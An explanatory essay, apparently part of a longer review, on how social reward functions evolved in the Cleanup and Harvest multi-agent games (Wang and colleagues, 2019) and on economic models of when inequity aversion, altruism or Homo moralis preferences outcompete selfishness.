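In 2019, Wang and colleagues let a social reward evolve in Cleanup and Harvest, the two games where Hughes and colleagues had tested guilt and envy. Hughes and colleagues had suggested the experiment as an extension of their work, and three of the six authors of the 2019 paper had also worked on the earlier one. Under the right conditions, the evolved rewards led to as much cooperation as hand-written inequity aversion. However, the evolved weights look more like a response to how much the whole group was earning than a comparison of who was ahead.

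### What each agent inherited

The program drew five agents for each episode from a population of 50. It ran 500 copies of the game in parallel, so each agent filled about 50 places at a time.

Each agent had a policy network, which chose its actions, and a reward network, which computed its intrinsic reward u:

u = v₁ · max(w₁·f + b₁, 0) + v₂ · max(w₂·f + b₂, 0)

Here f is a list of five numbers, one for each player, with the agent's own number first. Each of the two terms is a hinge unit, also called a hidden unit, as described earlier. The lists w₁ and w₂ hold the weights that the units apply to the five numbers. The biases b₁ and b₂ shift the point at which each unit switches on. The output weights v₁ and v₂ determine whether each unit adds to the agent's reward or subtracts from it, and by how much.

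Wang and colleagues tried two kinds of input. In the backward-looking version, each player's number was a running total of its extrinsic rewards that kept 97.5 per cent of its value from one step to the next, so an apple counted for half as much after about 27 steps. In the forward-looking version, the number was the player's own estimate of its future extrinsic reward. The researchers stopped the training signal from passing through these estimates into other agents' networks, so each agent still learned separately.

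The policy network also received the agent's last action and its last extrinsic and intrinsic rewards as inputs. An agent could therefore react to its intrinsic reward during an episode as well as learn from it.

The reward networks evolved through population-based training, which trains many agents at once while copying and mutating the settings of the more successful ones. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) divides the copying and mutating into two operations. "Exploit" replaces a member's network weights and settings with those of a better member, and "explore" randomly changes the copied settings. Each member goes through both when it is ready, for example after a minimum number of training steps, while the others keep training.

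Wang and colleagues used the method to evolve the reward network, the learning rate and a setting that encourages agents to vary their actions. The mutation rate was 0.1. Mutations raised or lowered reward weights by 0.1 and the other two values by 20 per cent.

The reward networks may have gone through few rounds of selection. The researchers examined the evolved weights after 150 million training steps. If the 4-million-step wait before evolution acted restarted after every copy, a reward network could go through at most about 37 rounds, compared with the 300 to 400 generations in Kanagawa and Doya's simulation. A weight with a one-in-ten chance of mutating in each round would change about four times, which would move it by 0.4 at most. Any large weights would then come mainly from the starting population, and the paper does not give their initial range.

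### Who played with whom

In the simplest setup, each agent had its own reward network, played with randomly chosen co-players, and was selected on its own return. This setup comes closest to testing whether a preference for fairness can spread among competing individuals. Wang and colleagues expected it to fail because selfish agents would meet cooperators as often as cooperators did.

The second arrangement, assortative matchmaking, kept the individual reward networks but changed which agents played together. The program ranked the agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those of similar rank. In Cleanup, an agent's score was the number of steps it had spent cleaning in its last episode. In Harvest, agents that had earned less than the average player counted as more cooperative. The researchers call this a greenbeard strategy, after the biologists' term for a visible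 trait that lets cooperators recognise each other.

Suppose that 10 of the 50 agents clean. With random matching, a cleaner has on average 0.73 other cleaners among its four co-players, while a non-cleaner has 0.82. The non-cleaner is therefore better off even before counting what the cleaner gives up by cleaning. With ranking, the ten cleaners form two groups of their own, and the other 40 agents play in groups where nobody cleans and no apples grow.

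The Harvest score is cruder. A fine lowers an agent's return by 50, which makes the agent look more cooperative regardless of why it was fined. The paper also does not specify which players the average covers. If it covers only the five in an episode, five restrained players with equal returns score the same as five greedy ones. If it covers the whole population, members of a successful cooperative group look greedy because they earn more than most. The score therefore works best while restrained and greedy agents still play together.

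Shared reward networks made such a signal unnecessary. The reward networks formed a separate population from the policies. For each episode, the program drew five policies and one reward network shared by all five players. Selection then copied policies according to what each player had earned, and reward networks according to what the five had earned together.

Suppose a reward network leads two players to clean while the other three eat 200 apples each. Each cleaner's policy scores 0 and each eater's policy scores 200, but the reward network scores the group's total, 600. A selfish reward network under which nobody cleans scores 0. Selection among reward networks therefore favours those that get somebody to clean, even though selection among policies still favours eating.

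All five players carry the same reward network, so the group's return is five times their average return, and ranking networks by either gives the same order. The important change is that a reward network never shares an episode with a different one, so it cannot lose to a more selfish network in the same group. Wang and colleagues treat assortative matchmaking and shared networks as separate in theory, but at the level of the reward function, sharing amounts to perfect assortment.

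Sharing also makes it harder to tell how a reward network gained its fitness. Policies changed reward networks from one episode to the next, so each policy did most of its learning under networks other than its current one. A few hundred more steps could hardly undo what it had learned. But the policy could see its last intrinsic reward, so an agent might learn, for example, to eat less whenever that reward fell. The reward network would then work partly as a signal that coordinates the group and only partly as a preference. Wang and colleagues compare the method to evolving a form of communication, though for a different reason. They do not report testing a policy that could not see the intrinsic reward.

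### How much the groups earned

The returns below are totals for the five players, with fines subtracted. Without a reward network, groups ended up at about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest, the return a Harvest group gets if everyone picks apples as fast as possible. Wang and colleagues plotted the other returns as training curves and described them by comparison.

| Reward network | Matching | Input | Cleanup | Harvest |
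|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | None | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | Assortative | None | Same as baseline | Same as baseline |
| Individual | Random | Past rewards | No better than baseline | Moderately better |
| Individual | Assortative | Past rewards | Very high | Very high |
| Shared | Random | Past rewards | Very high | Very high |
| Shared | Random | Expected rewards | Better than baseline, but generally worse and less stable than with past rewards | Better than baseline, but generally worse and less stable than with past rewards |

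With random matching, individual reward networks brought little benefit. The researchers' explanation is that separate networks "tend to be evolved selfishly".

Assortative matchmaking did not help agents without a reward network either. This is probably because an agent that cleans gets better partners only in its next episode, while it learns from reward within the current one. Selection can respond to the later benefit because fitness averages over many episodes. But without a reward network, selection can only copy policies that happen to clean, and those policies then keep learning from apples and fines alone. An inherited reward for cooperating would keep an agent cleaning during its lifetime.

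Shared networks did as well as both assortative matchmaking and the hand-written inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues. The second comparison is only approximate because the researchers took the hand-written version's returns from the earlier paper, which used a different learning algorithm.

Expected rewards probably worked less well than past rewards because agents first had to learn to predict their own future rewards. Until they did, the reward network received inaccurate predictions, whereas past rewards were accurate from the start. When Wang and colleagues let the training signal pass between agents through these predictions, the agents performed very well. The researchers did not pursue this version because it lets agents train one another's networks, which animals cannot do.

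It is uncertain how reliably these results would recur, because the error bands on the curves show only variation among the agents in a population. These agents copy one another's networks and play in the same games, so they are not independent tests. Finding out whether cooperation, or a particular set of weights, evolves regularly would require evolving several populations from separate starts.

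### Equality, fines and the timing of the harvest

Returns alone give little idea of how a group behaved, so Wang and colleagues also measured equality, the number of fines and, in Harvest, how long the apples lasted. Their equality measure is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. With N players whose returns are R₁ to R_N, the formula that Hughes and colleagues gave is

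equality = 1 − Σ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N · ΣRᵢ)

where the upper sum runs over all ordered pairs of players. Five equal returns give 1. If two players clean and earn nothing while the other three earn equal amounts, equality is 0.6, and if one player earns everything, it is 0.2. When nobody earns anything, the formula divides zero by zero, so equality means little in a Cleanup group that never cleans.

In Harvest, equality was very high with backward-looking reward networks and tended to be lower with forward-looking ones. In Cleanup, it fluctuated during training and was generally lower than in Harvest, even in groups with high returns. Wang and colleagues note that equality is not necessarily optimal in Cleanup. The river and the apple field are far apart, so a group may collect more if some agents specialise in cleaning.

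Neither result is strong evidence about the agents' preferences. Wei and colleagues found high equality in Harvest with every method they compared and concluded that equality may be easy to achieve there. Unequal earnings in Cleanup would not rule out guilt, because two agents also did much of the cleaning in the groups of guilty agents that Hughes and colleagues studied.

In Harvest, agents with individual or forward-looking reward networks fined each other more than agents with backward-looking shared networks. Eight fines reduced a group's return by 408, as much as a baseline group earned in a whole episode, so Wang and colleagues attribute the differences in return largely to fines. Fines were much rarer in Cleanup.

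Hand-coded envy had produced cooperation in Harvest by leading agents to fine greedy neighbours. The agents with backward-looking shared networks fined less than those with individual networks and still did well, so they may have learned restraint in some other way. This isn't certain, because fines would also be rare if the threat of being fined was enough to deter greed.

The results for the individual networks fit envy better. Agents with these networks fined more and earned moderately more than the baseline, roughly as we would expect from policing. But spite would also lead to fines, and the researchers did not publish the networks' weights.

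The last measure, sustainability, is the average time step at which players received positive rewards. If a group ate steadily throughout a 1,000-step episode, the average would be about 500. In Harvest, agents without a reward network collected apples extremely quickly, while agents with one spread their eating over much more of the episode. Wang and colleagues did not report the measure for Cleanup, where they considered it meaningless.

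### Whether the evolved reward compares players

Wang and colleagues examined the weights of the backward-looking shared networks, which had resolved the dilemmas best. They write that the output weights v₁ and v₂ approximately correspond to a combination of the strengths of envy and guilt. Du and colleagues later summarised the experiment as using population-based training to set those two strengths. That interpretation would be right only if the hidden units compared the agent with its co-players, which depends on the first-layer weights, w₁ and w₂. Wang and colleagues report that these tended to take arbitrary but positive values.

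Comparing an agent's running total with those of its co-players requires weights of opposite signs. Suppose the agent has 10 and its four co-players have 2 each, or the agent has 2 and the others have 4 each. The group's total is 18 in both cases, but the agent is ahead in the first and behind in the second. The table gives the output of two possible hidden units, both with a bias of 0.

| Weights of the hidden unit | Agent has 10, others 2 each | Agent has 2, others 4 each |
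|---|---|---|
| 1 for the agent, −0.25 for each co-player | 10 − 2 = 8 | 2 − 4 = −2, so the output is 0 |
| 0.2 for every player | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The unit whose weights have opposite signs outputs the agent's lead over the others' average. The unit with positive weights outputs the group's average, which is the same in both situations. Unequal positive weights, such as 0.4 for the agent and 0.1 for each of the others, would give different outputs of 4.8 and 2.4. But these outputs would not measure the agent's lead, because an extra apple for a co-player would raise either one by 0.1, while the agent's lead would shrink.

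If agents disliked being ahead of or behind the others' average, the evolved weights would therefore make one hidden unit measure the agent's lead and the other its shortfall, and both units would lower the reward.

| Part of the network | Needed for inequity aversion | Evolved in Cleanup | Evolved in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer weights | Opposite signs for the agent and its co-players | Mostly positive | Mostly positive |
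| Output weights | Both negative, or one of them zero if there is only envy or only guilt | One close to zero | Both large, with opposite signs |

In Cleanup, only one hidden unit had much effect. With positive weights, such a unit makes a co-player's gain either always good or always bad for the agent, whoever is ahead. Wang and colleagues conclude that it was enough for agents to find other agents' rewards intrinsically rewarding. That preference is altruism or concern for the group's total rather than inequity aversion, because an inequity-averse agent would be worse off when someone ahead of it gained more.

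Even small weights can make such a preference strong. If the output weight is 1, the bias is 0 and the first-layer weights are 0.2 for every player, an apple eaten by a co-player raises the agent's intrinsic reward by 0.2 at that step and by a little less at each later one. With the discount factor of 0.99, this adds up to about 5.8. If the agent eats the apple itself, it also gets the extrinsic reward of 1, for a total of about 6.8. The agent would therefore gain nearly as much from a co-player's apple as from its own, which would give it a good reason to clean. It would also have a reason not to fine anyone, because each hit lowers the group's total reward by 51.

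Harvest is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents there perhaps needed a more complex reward function to ensure that others did not over-exploit the apples. Opposite output weights could do this without any comparison. If z is a weighted total of everyone's recent rewards, a network might compute

u = max(z + 1, 0) − 3 · max(z − 5, 0)

This rises to 6 when z is 5, then falls to 0 at 8 and to −4 at 10. Such a reward would encourage agents to let the group eat, but not too fast. These numbers are only an illustration, because the paper reports that the biases showed a pattern similar to that of the output weights but not how the two combined within a network.

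Output weights with opposite signs could also produce a different kind of comparison. Suppose one unit gives more weight to the agent's own rewards and adds to u, while the other gives more weight to co-players' rewards and subtracts from u. The network might then reward an agent for its own earnings and penalise it for those of others, even though every first-layer weight is positive. This preference is spiteful while both units are active, because a co-player's gain lowers the agent's reward whether the agent is ahead or behind. The effect of that gain changes only when a weighted total crosses a threshold, not when one player overtakes another, so such a network could at most imitate inequity aversion within a certain range of earnings.

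Wang and colleagues attribute the arbitrary first-layer weights to random matching. Any agent could appear in any co-player position, so there was little advantage in having particular weights for particular positions. This explains why the co-players' weights did not specialise, but not why the agent's own weight stayed positive. The agent's own number always came first, so selection could have given that weight the opposite sign if comparing the agent's number with its co-players' had raised group returns. Alternatively, the weights may have started out positive and mutated too little to change sign, in which case they would reveal little about what selection favoured.

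The researchers mention inequity aversion when explaining why evolved rewards help. They argue that such rewards turn the group's long-term success into an immediate incentive for each learner and expose signals of how selfish an agent currently is. They think inequity aversion is one of several mechanisms that could use these signals, but they do not claim that it evolved.

### What the published weights leave open

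The paper shows the distributions of the output weights and biases, but not which values occurred together in one network. A more direct test would feed each evolved network pairs of situations like those above, give a co-player one more apple, and record whether the agent's intrinsic reward rises or falls. Inequity aversion requires a rise when the agent is ahead of that co-player and a fall when it is behind. The researchers had everything they needed for this test, but the paper does not include it.

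The paper also discusses the weights from only one of the successful arrangements, the shared reward networks. Individual reward networks also produced very high returns under assortative matchmaking, even though selection acted on each agent's own return. Their weights would show what kind of preference spreads when agents compete as individuals but mostly meet others that behave like them.

It also does not compare the evolved weights with those of networks that mutated without selection, which would show whether selection made the first-layer weights positive. If unselected networks had positive weights too, the sign analysis would still describe how the agents' rewards worked, but it would no longer suggest that selection had favored this over a comparison between agents' rewards.

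Wang and colleagues also suggested replacing the agents' exact knowledge of everyone's rewards with noisy or local signals, something like a smile or a frown, and perhaps allowing deception. They wondered whether kin selection or reciprocity would lead to different reward weights, and whether assortative matching could emerge without a program that ranks the agents.

### Work since 2019

Searches of preprints and the wider web found no study from 2025 or 2026 that repeats or extends the experiment. In their 2023 review, Du and colleagues describe the successful variant as a model of group selection. They consider its result expected, because biologists have known since Darwin that selection on individual fitness does not by itself produce altruism. That view may partly explain the lack of follow-ups, but it leaves open which social preference evolves once conditions favour cooperation.

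The amount of computation required may be another reason. Mohamed and colleagues trained their agents in Cleanup and Commons Harvest for 5 million steps, only 1 million more than the 4 million that Wang and colleagues set aside to assess fitness before evolution began.

*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* describes a setup similar to assortative matchmaking. In one of its example networks, two agents have a 0.9 chance of being neighbours if they share a genotype and a 0.1 chance if they don't, so agents play the prisoner's dilemma mostly with others of the same genotype. But the designers specified the agents' concern for relatives by hand.

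The experiment could also score groups differently. In *Incentivising cooperation by judging a group's performance by its weakest member*, Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze (2025) gave each group the score of its lowest performer, both in evolving neural networks and in reinforcement learning, and report that this led to more equitable behaviour. In the earlier Cleanup example, a group with returns of 0, 0, 200, 200 and 200 has a total of 600 and would beat a group in which everyone earns 100. Under the weakest-member rule, the second group wins by 100 to 0. This rule would directly select reward networks for equalising earnings, so inequity aversion might evolve more easily, but the scoring would already favour equality.

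## When selection favours fair-minded agents over selfish ones

In the experiment by Wang, Hughes and colleagues, separately inherited reward functions led to high levels of cooperation only when cooperators mostly met other cooperators. Earlier, simpler models from economics help explain this result. In these models, fair-minded players can outcompete selfish ones if others recognise them or if they mostly meet one another, but selfish players win among strangers paired at random. The same conditions that favour fairness also favour several other preferences, some of which start to spread more easily.

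### How a costly preference can pay

Güth and Yaari introduced the indirect evolutionary approach in 1992. In these models, players meet in pairs and act on their preferences. Only material payoffs determine which preferences spread, just as a learning agent's fitness does not include its intrinsic reward.

As Torsell recounts, Güth and Yaari applied the approach to the ultimatum game. Players who rejected small offers and made fairly large ones could outcompete selfish players, but only if players could see which type they faced. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) explain such results by separating two effects of a preference. The direct effect is on the holder's own choice. A selfish player already makes the choice that earns the most against whatever the other player does, so any other choice earns the same or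 less. The indirect effect is on the other player, who may act differently towards someone known to have that preference. A preference that directly lowers its holder's earnings spreads when the indirect gain is larger than the direct loss.

*Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games* (Güth and Napel, 2006) compares a game that has both effects with one that has only the direct effect. In the ultimatum game, a proposer who can see how much the receiver minds being behind offers just enough to avoid a refusal. With the paper's utility function, a receiver who doesn't mind at all gets nothing, one with an aversion of 0.5 gets 31 per cent of the pie, and one with an aversion of 1 gets 41 per cent. The receiver accepts, so it never loses its share by refusing. Selection therefore favours a stronger aversion, up to the point where it would make the same player too generous as a proposer.

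The dictator game is the same except that the receiver cannot refuse the offer. The receiver's preferences therefore no longer matter, and a dislike of being ahead only makes proposers give money away. If each player is equally likely to be the proposer, a player who gives half earns a quarter of the pie on average against one who gives nothing, while the other earns three quarters, so any aversion strong enough to change an offer dies out. When players face both games, the outcome depends partly on whether they can have a different level of aversion in each.

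### Fair and selfish players in a prisoner's dilemma

We can work out each condition exactly in a small prisoner's dilemma with two players. Each player either cooperates, which lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, or defects, which changes neither payoff. The table shows the material payoffs and the utility of a player with Fehr-Schmidt preferences.

| Own choice | Partner's choice | Material payoff | Fair player's utility | Utility if α = β = 0.5 |
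|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | Cooperate | 3 | 3 − 4β | 1 |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Defect | Defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperate | Defect | −1 | −1 − 4α | −3 |

A selfish player always defects, because 3 is more than 2 and 0 is more than −1. A fair player returns cooperation if 2 is more than 3 − 4β, that is, if β is above 1/4. It defects against a defector whatever its α.

A fair player that is unsure what its partner will do cooperates only if it thinks its partner will cooperate with a probability of at least (1 + 4α) / (4α + 4β). This threshold is 3/4 when α = β = 0.5, and about 0.91 with the average human estimates of α = 0.53 and β = 0.33. Envy raises the threshold because it makes being cheated more unpleasant.

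When players can see each other's types, two fair players can cooperate and earn 2 each, while any pair with a selfish member defects and earns 0. If a fraction q of the population is fair, fair players earn 2q on average and selfish ones earn 0, so fairness spreads even when it is rare. In a pair of fair players, each gives up 1 by not exploiting the other, but gets 3 from a partner who would have defected against a selfish player.

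This assumes that two fair players cooperate. Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium for them, so neither would want to change its choice alone. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* criticises indirect models more generally for assuming that agents always play a Nash equilibrium. Other models replace equilibrium play with learning.

If types are hidden and partners are random, fair players can no longer single out selfish ones. A rare selfish player in a fair population earns 3 from almost every partner, while the residents earn 2, so it invades. As long as the fair players keep cooperating, they earn 3q − 1 on average, where q is the proportion of fair players, and the selfish ones always earn 1 more. Once the selfish share passes a quarter, fair players with α = β = 0.5 no longer expect enough cooperation and start defecting too. Everyone then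 earns 0, so selection no longer favours either type, and some players may still have the preference for fairness.

Fair-minded mutants in a population of defectors expect defection, so they defect and earn 0 like everyone else. Their numbers then change only by chance, which biologists call drift, so a positive β could become common even though selection doesn't favour it.

Suppose types stay hidden, but each player meets its own type with probability σ and a randomly drawn partner otherwise. A rare selfish player then meets a fair partner with probability 1 − σ and earns 3(1 − σ) on average. When σ is above 1/3, this is less than the 2 that the fair residents earn, so the selfish type can't spread.

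It is harder for fair players to become established. With σ = 0.4, cooperating fair players would earn more than selfish ones at any mix, but while they are rare they expect cooperation only about 40 per cent of the time. With α = β = 0.5, they have to drift to 58 per cent of the population before they prefer to cooperate. With the same guilt but no envy, 17 per cent would be enough. In this game, envy doesn't protect fair players from selfish ones, since they would refuse to cooperate with known defectors anyway, and it makes it harder for guilt to become established.

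### How much others need to see

Recognition doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose that each player sees its partner's type with probability p and otherwise knows only how common each type is. A rare selfish player in a fair population gets 3 only from partners who fail to recognise it, so it earns 3(1 − p), which is less than the residents' 2 when p is above 1/3. If recognition is combined with assortment, the selfish player earns 3(1 − σ)(1 − p). When σ and p are both 0.2, it earns 1.92, just below the residents' 2, although neither recognition nor assortment would be enough alone at that level.

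Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya studied this kind of partial recognition in 2007, with random matching and all possible preferences. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) reports that their study found only efficient outcomes can survive when types are fully visible, while self-interested behaviour is robust when types are completely hidden. An outcome is efficient here if the players could not earn more by both switching to the same alternative strategy.

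*Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) describes inefficient outcomes as vulnerable to a "secret handshake", in which mutants behave like the residents when they meet them but do something more profitable among themselves. Fair players who enter a population of defectors do this if everyone's type is visible.

Ok and Vega-Redondo reached a similar conclusion in 2001 for agents that cannot observe each other's types. According to Güth and Napel's summary, only preferences that match material payoffs survive if interacting groups are small compared with the population. In small populations, selection can also reward agents for lowering a rival's payoff.

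A small chance of recognising another player's preferences can help cooperation start without helping inequity aversion. Tu and Juang give an example of a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection is unstable for any positive probability of seeing the other player's preferences. In the example used here, mutants who cooperate whenever they recognise their own kind earn 2p on average when they meet each other, which is more than the residents' 0 however small p is. But inequity-averse mutants would not necessarily cooperate when they recognise each other, because each may defect if it has not recognised the other. With α = β = 0.5, a mutant that recognises another cooperates only if p is at least 3/4.

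These theorems show which outcomes survive, but not which preferences produce them. Tu and Juang allow every possible preference and note that mutants who behave like the residents can always coexist with them. Finding that evolution led to cooperation would therefore not show which preference produced it.

The agents in Wang, Hughes and colleagues' study could watch each other act but could not see each other's reward networks, and their co-players changed every episode. With random matching, this setup is probably closer to the case where types are hidden, although agents could learn something about a co-player's type from its behaviour early in a long episode.

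### Kim and Lee's bargaining game

Kim and Lee (2023), in *Evolution of fairness in the divide-a-lottery game*, tested how strongly inequity aversion depends on visible types. Two players divide a pie whose size is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The first player bids x, and the second sees that bid and responds with y. They learn the size of the pie only after both have bid. If the pie covers both bids, each player gets what it bid, and otherwise neither gets anything. The first player's expected payoff is therefore x(1 − x − y), and the second player's is y(1 − x − y).

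A rational player maximises this payoff. A fair player maximises the payoff minus a weight times (x − y)², so it dislikes being ahead as much as being behind. Two rational players bid 0.5 and 0.25. The first uses its position to demand a lot, which leaves the second with little, and the bids fit the pie only a quarter of the time. A fair second player would not lower its bid as far, so a rational first player who knows this asks for less. With a weight of 1, the first bid falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and the second player's expected payoff nearly doubles, from 0.063 to 0.122.

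The table gives the average payoffs for that weight when each player is equally likely to go first, calculated from Kim and Lee's formulas.

| Player | Against a rational player | Against a fair player |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 0.094 | 0.107 |
| Fair | 0.119 | 0.115 |

Kim and Lee found that a fair player does better than a selfish one against either type of partner, for every positive weight up to 1. As a result, only fair players survive when types are known.

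The game also shows why a preference may lower a player's payoff only slightly when players can vary their choices gradually. If the first player bids 0.5, the second earns most by bidding 0.25, but bidding 0.26 lowers its payoff only from 0.0625 to 0.0624. McAvoy and colleagues point out that small departures from the selfish choice generally cause a very small direct loss, which even a modest indirect gain can outweigh. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the only alternative to defecting lowers a player's payoff by 1.

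The result changes when players know only how common each type is. If nearly everyone is rational, a rational first player bids 0.5 whoever it faces. A fair second player still answers with a high bid, 0.375 for a weight of 1, so the bids usually exceed the pie. A rare fair player earns about 0.081 on average, compared with 0.094 for the rational majority, because its high bid still directly lowers its payoff and it no longer gains from the first player adjusting to its type.

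In Kim and Lee's simulations of this case, only rational players survived for most weights and starting populations. Both types coexisted when the weight and the initial share of fair players were high. Kim and Lee say that even slight uncertainty about types can undermine the success of fairness. However, their equations compare only full knowledge of individual players' types with none, so they do not establish how much uncertainty is needed to undermine it.

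In a third version, which falls between the two, knowing the types of a few neighbours allowed fair players to take over but did not guarantee it. Kim and Lee placed 100 players on a circle, where each bargained with neighbours up to ten places away but knew the types of only the nearest ones. Players switched type when neighbours of the other type earned more. Fair players took over when they were common at the start and had a high weight. When fair players with a high weight started out rare, rational players mostly won. With low weights, the two types could coexist.

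### Assortment and Homo moralis

Assortment favours cooperation even if nobody can recognise anybody, but the preference that economists have linked to it most closely is not inequity aversion. In 2013, Alger and Weibull studied hidden types and a fixed degree of assortment. They found that selection favours what they called Homo moralis, a player with the utility

u = (1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x)

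Here π(x, y) is the player's material payoff when it chooses x and its partner chooses y, and π(x, x) is what it would earn if its partner also chose x. As Wang and Wu summarise the result, this preference succeeds when its weight κ equals the degree of assortment.

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers the first payoff by 1 whatever the partner does, but raises the hypothetical payoff from 0 to 2. Homo moralis therefore cooperates when 2κ is more than 1 − κ, which again means when κ is above 1/3. If κ equals σ, it cooperates at the same levels of assortment that let a fair population resist selfish newcomers.

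Homo moralis, however, never compares its payoff with its partner's, and it would cooperate even with a known defector, whereas an inequity-averse player would stop cooperating. *Evolution of semi-Kantian preferences in two-player assortative interactions* (Alger and Lehmann, 2023) extends this work to populations divided into groups, including cases where players recognise each other's types and adjust their preferences accordingly.

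The threshold of 1/3 is a case of Hamilton's rule, which says that a gene for helping can spread when the benefit times the relatedness of helper and recipient exceeds the cost. Here the benefit is 3 and the cost is 1, so relatedness must exceed 1/3. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* turned the rule into a reward for learning agents. Each agent has a sequence of genes, and the similarity h of two agents is the fraction of positions at which their genes match. An agent's reward in each game is its own payoff plus h times its partner's.

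In one experiment, 64 agents each had a different combination of six genes, with two variants per gene. They played prisoner's dilemmas against one another and learned separately how to treat each opponent, without being told its genes. They learned to cooperate with opponents genetically similar enough to satisfy Hamilton's rule. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, that would mean opponents who shared at least three of the six genes. When the agents learned only from their own payoffs, they all defected.

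In a second experiment, the agents could not tell opponents apart, so they had to treat everyone alike. They belonged to eight communities, each with its own genotype. They cooperated more when the benefit of cooperation was larger. They also cooperated more when fewer links connected different communities, because more of their partners then shared their genotype.

The designers wrote this reward by hand and the genotypes did not evolve, so no selfish mutant could arise to compete with agents that had it. The reward is also altruistic rather than inequity-averse, because a relative's gain always raises it, even when the relative is already ahead.

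### When agents choose their partners

Assortment can also arise from the agents' own choices, without a program ranking them as in the Cleanup and Harvest experiment. Wang and Wu model a large population whose members choose both partners and actions, in any symmetric two-player game with a finite number of actions. A matching is stable if every pair plays an equilibrium and no two agents would both prefer to leave their partners for each other. In the prisoner's dilemma with visible types, two fair players paired with selfish partners would leave them and cooperate with each other. All fair players therefore end up together and get a payoff of 2, while selfish players are left with one another and get 0.

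Selection would not favour inequity aversion in every game. Suppose two players each choose to clean or eat. If one cleans while the other eats, the cleaner earns 1 and the eater 9. If both clean, they earn 3 each, and if both eat, they earn nothing. Two selfish players can toss a coin for the roles and earn 5 each on average. For inequity-averse players with α = β = 0.8, the cleaner's utility would be −5.4 and the eater's 2.6, so they would rather both clean and earn 3 each, and selfish players would outcompete them. Inequity-averse players could avoid this loss if they judged equality over many rounds and took turns.

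Wang and Wu identify two classes of preferences that succeed across games when types are visible. Agents of the first class, which they call morally constrained selfish, care first about playing efficiently with their partner and only then about their own payoff. In the cleaning game, two of them would toss a coin for the roles. Although they don't value equality, their average payoffs would be equal, because an agent left with less could leave and share the roles with another of the same kind.

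Agents of the second class, called parochial efficient, value only interactions with their own type, where they want the largest joint payoff. They can succeed even when types are hidden and agents see only labels that may carry some information about type. Morally constrained selfish agents sometimes fail in that case. They may stay in a bad match because, if they propose a better arrangement to a stranger, the wrong type may accept and then exploit them. This risk does not deter parochial agents, because they get no utility from other types whatever those types do. Inequity-averse agents would probably have the same difficulty as morally constrained selfish agents, and envy would add to it.

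Partner choice may also favour a kind of fairness that allows unequal shares. Debove, Baumard and André (2017), in *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, modelled individuals who produce a resource together and choose partners by how they are willing to divide it. In both an analytical model and simulations, including some with neural networks, selection favoured dividing the benefits in proportion to each individual's contribution. A partner who does three quarters of the work gets three quarters of the benefits, whereas the Fehr-Schmidt formula treats any unequal division as a loss.

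### Which rivals win in the same game

The next table compares four preferences in the prisoner's dilemma. It shows whether a population with each preference resists a rare selfish newcomer, and whether the preference spreads when it is rare in a selfish population. Parochial agents are indifferent about how they treat strangers, so they are assumed to defect on anyone they recognise as a stranger.

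| Preference | Visible types, random partners: resists selfish newcomers | Visible types, random partners: spreads when rare | Hidden types, σ = 0.5: resists selfish newcomers | Hidden types, σ = 0.5: spreads when rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion, α = β = 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it drifts |
| Concern for the pair's total | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Homo moralis, κ = 0.5 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
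| Parochial efficiency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Inequity aversion has an advantage over unconditional cooperation when types are visible, because fair players can stop cooperating with a selfish partner. When types are hidden and assortment is moderate, the same caution keeps fair players from cooperating while they are rare. By contrast, players who care about the pair's total payoff cooperate from the start and earn 0.5 on average, compared with 0 for the selfish majority.

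This suggests one reason why inequity aversion did not clearly emerge in Cleanup. Wang, Hughes and colleagues' shared reward networks correspond to perfect assortment, where σ is 1. Every preference in the table can then sustain cooperation, and all of them earn 2, so selection doesn't favour comparing payoffs over valuing the total. Valuing the total also has a practical advantage, because cooperation then doesn't depend on trusting the other players.

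A fair population can also become vulnerable when players with another preference earn the same payoff. Suppose types are visible and everyone is fair. Players who care about the pair's total would also earn 2 in this population, so their share can drift upwards. If it passes two thirds, a selfish newcomer earns more than 2 on average by exploiting them, even though the fair players defect against it. The exploited players then decline relative to the fair ones, so fairness can recover if enough fair players remain.

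In *Evolutionarily Stable Preferences Against Multiple Mutations in Multi-Player Games* (2018), Tu and Juang study such invasions by several types of mutant at once, assuming that types are visible. As more types enter, an outcome must be more efficient to survive. In two-player games, a sufficiently efficient equilibrium can withstand any number of types if each player would lose by deviating alone. With more players, even a highly efficient equilibrium of this kind may fail, because some mutants can gain by changing their behaviour together. Results from two-player games therefore don't necessarily apply to the groups of five in Cleanup and Harvest.

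## How learning within a lifetime changes what selection favours

When players meet strangers at random and can't see each other's preferences, the equilibrium models give selfish players the advantage. Two other models keep the random pairing and hidden preferences but let each pair play many times and learn along the way. In Torsell's bargaining game, inequity-averse players then win. In most of the games that McAvoy and colleagues simulated, the winners cared about both equality and the pair's joint payoff. Even a hidden preference affects how its holder behaves, and a partner who learns from experience adjusts to that behaviour.

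### Bargaining partners who learn what to expect

Torsell's players divide 10 units in pairs. Each asks for 2.5, 5 or 7.5 without knowing the other's demand. If the two demands add up to 10 or less, both players get what they asked for, and otherwise neither gets anything. A selfish player's utility is the number of units it gets. An inequity-averse player subtracts from that a fixed fraction of the gap between the two payoffs, whoever is ahead, which is the two-player Fehr-Schmidt formula with α equal to β. In the main version both are 0.25, so an inequity-averse player who gets 2.5 while its partner gets 7.5 has a utility of 2.5 − 0.25 × 5, or 1.25.

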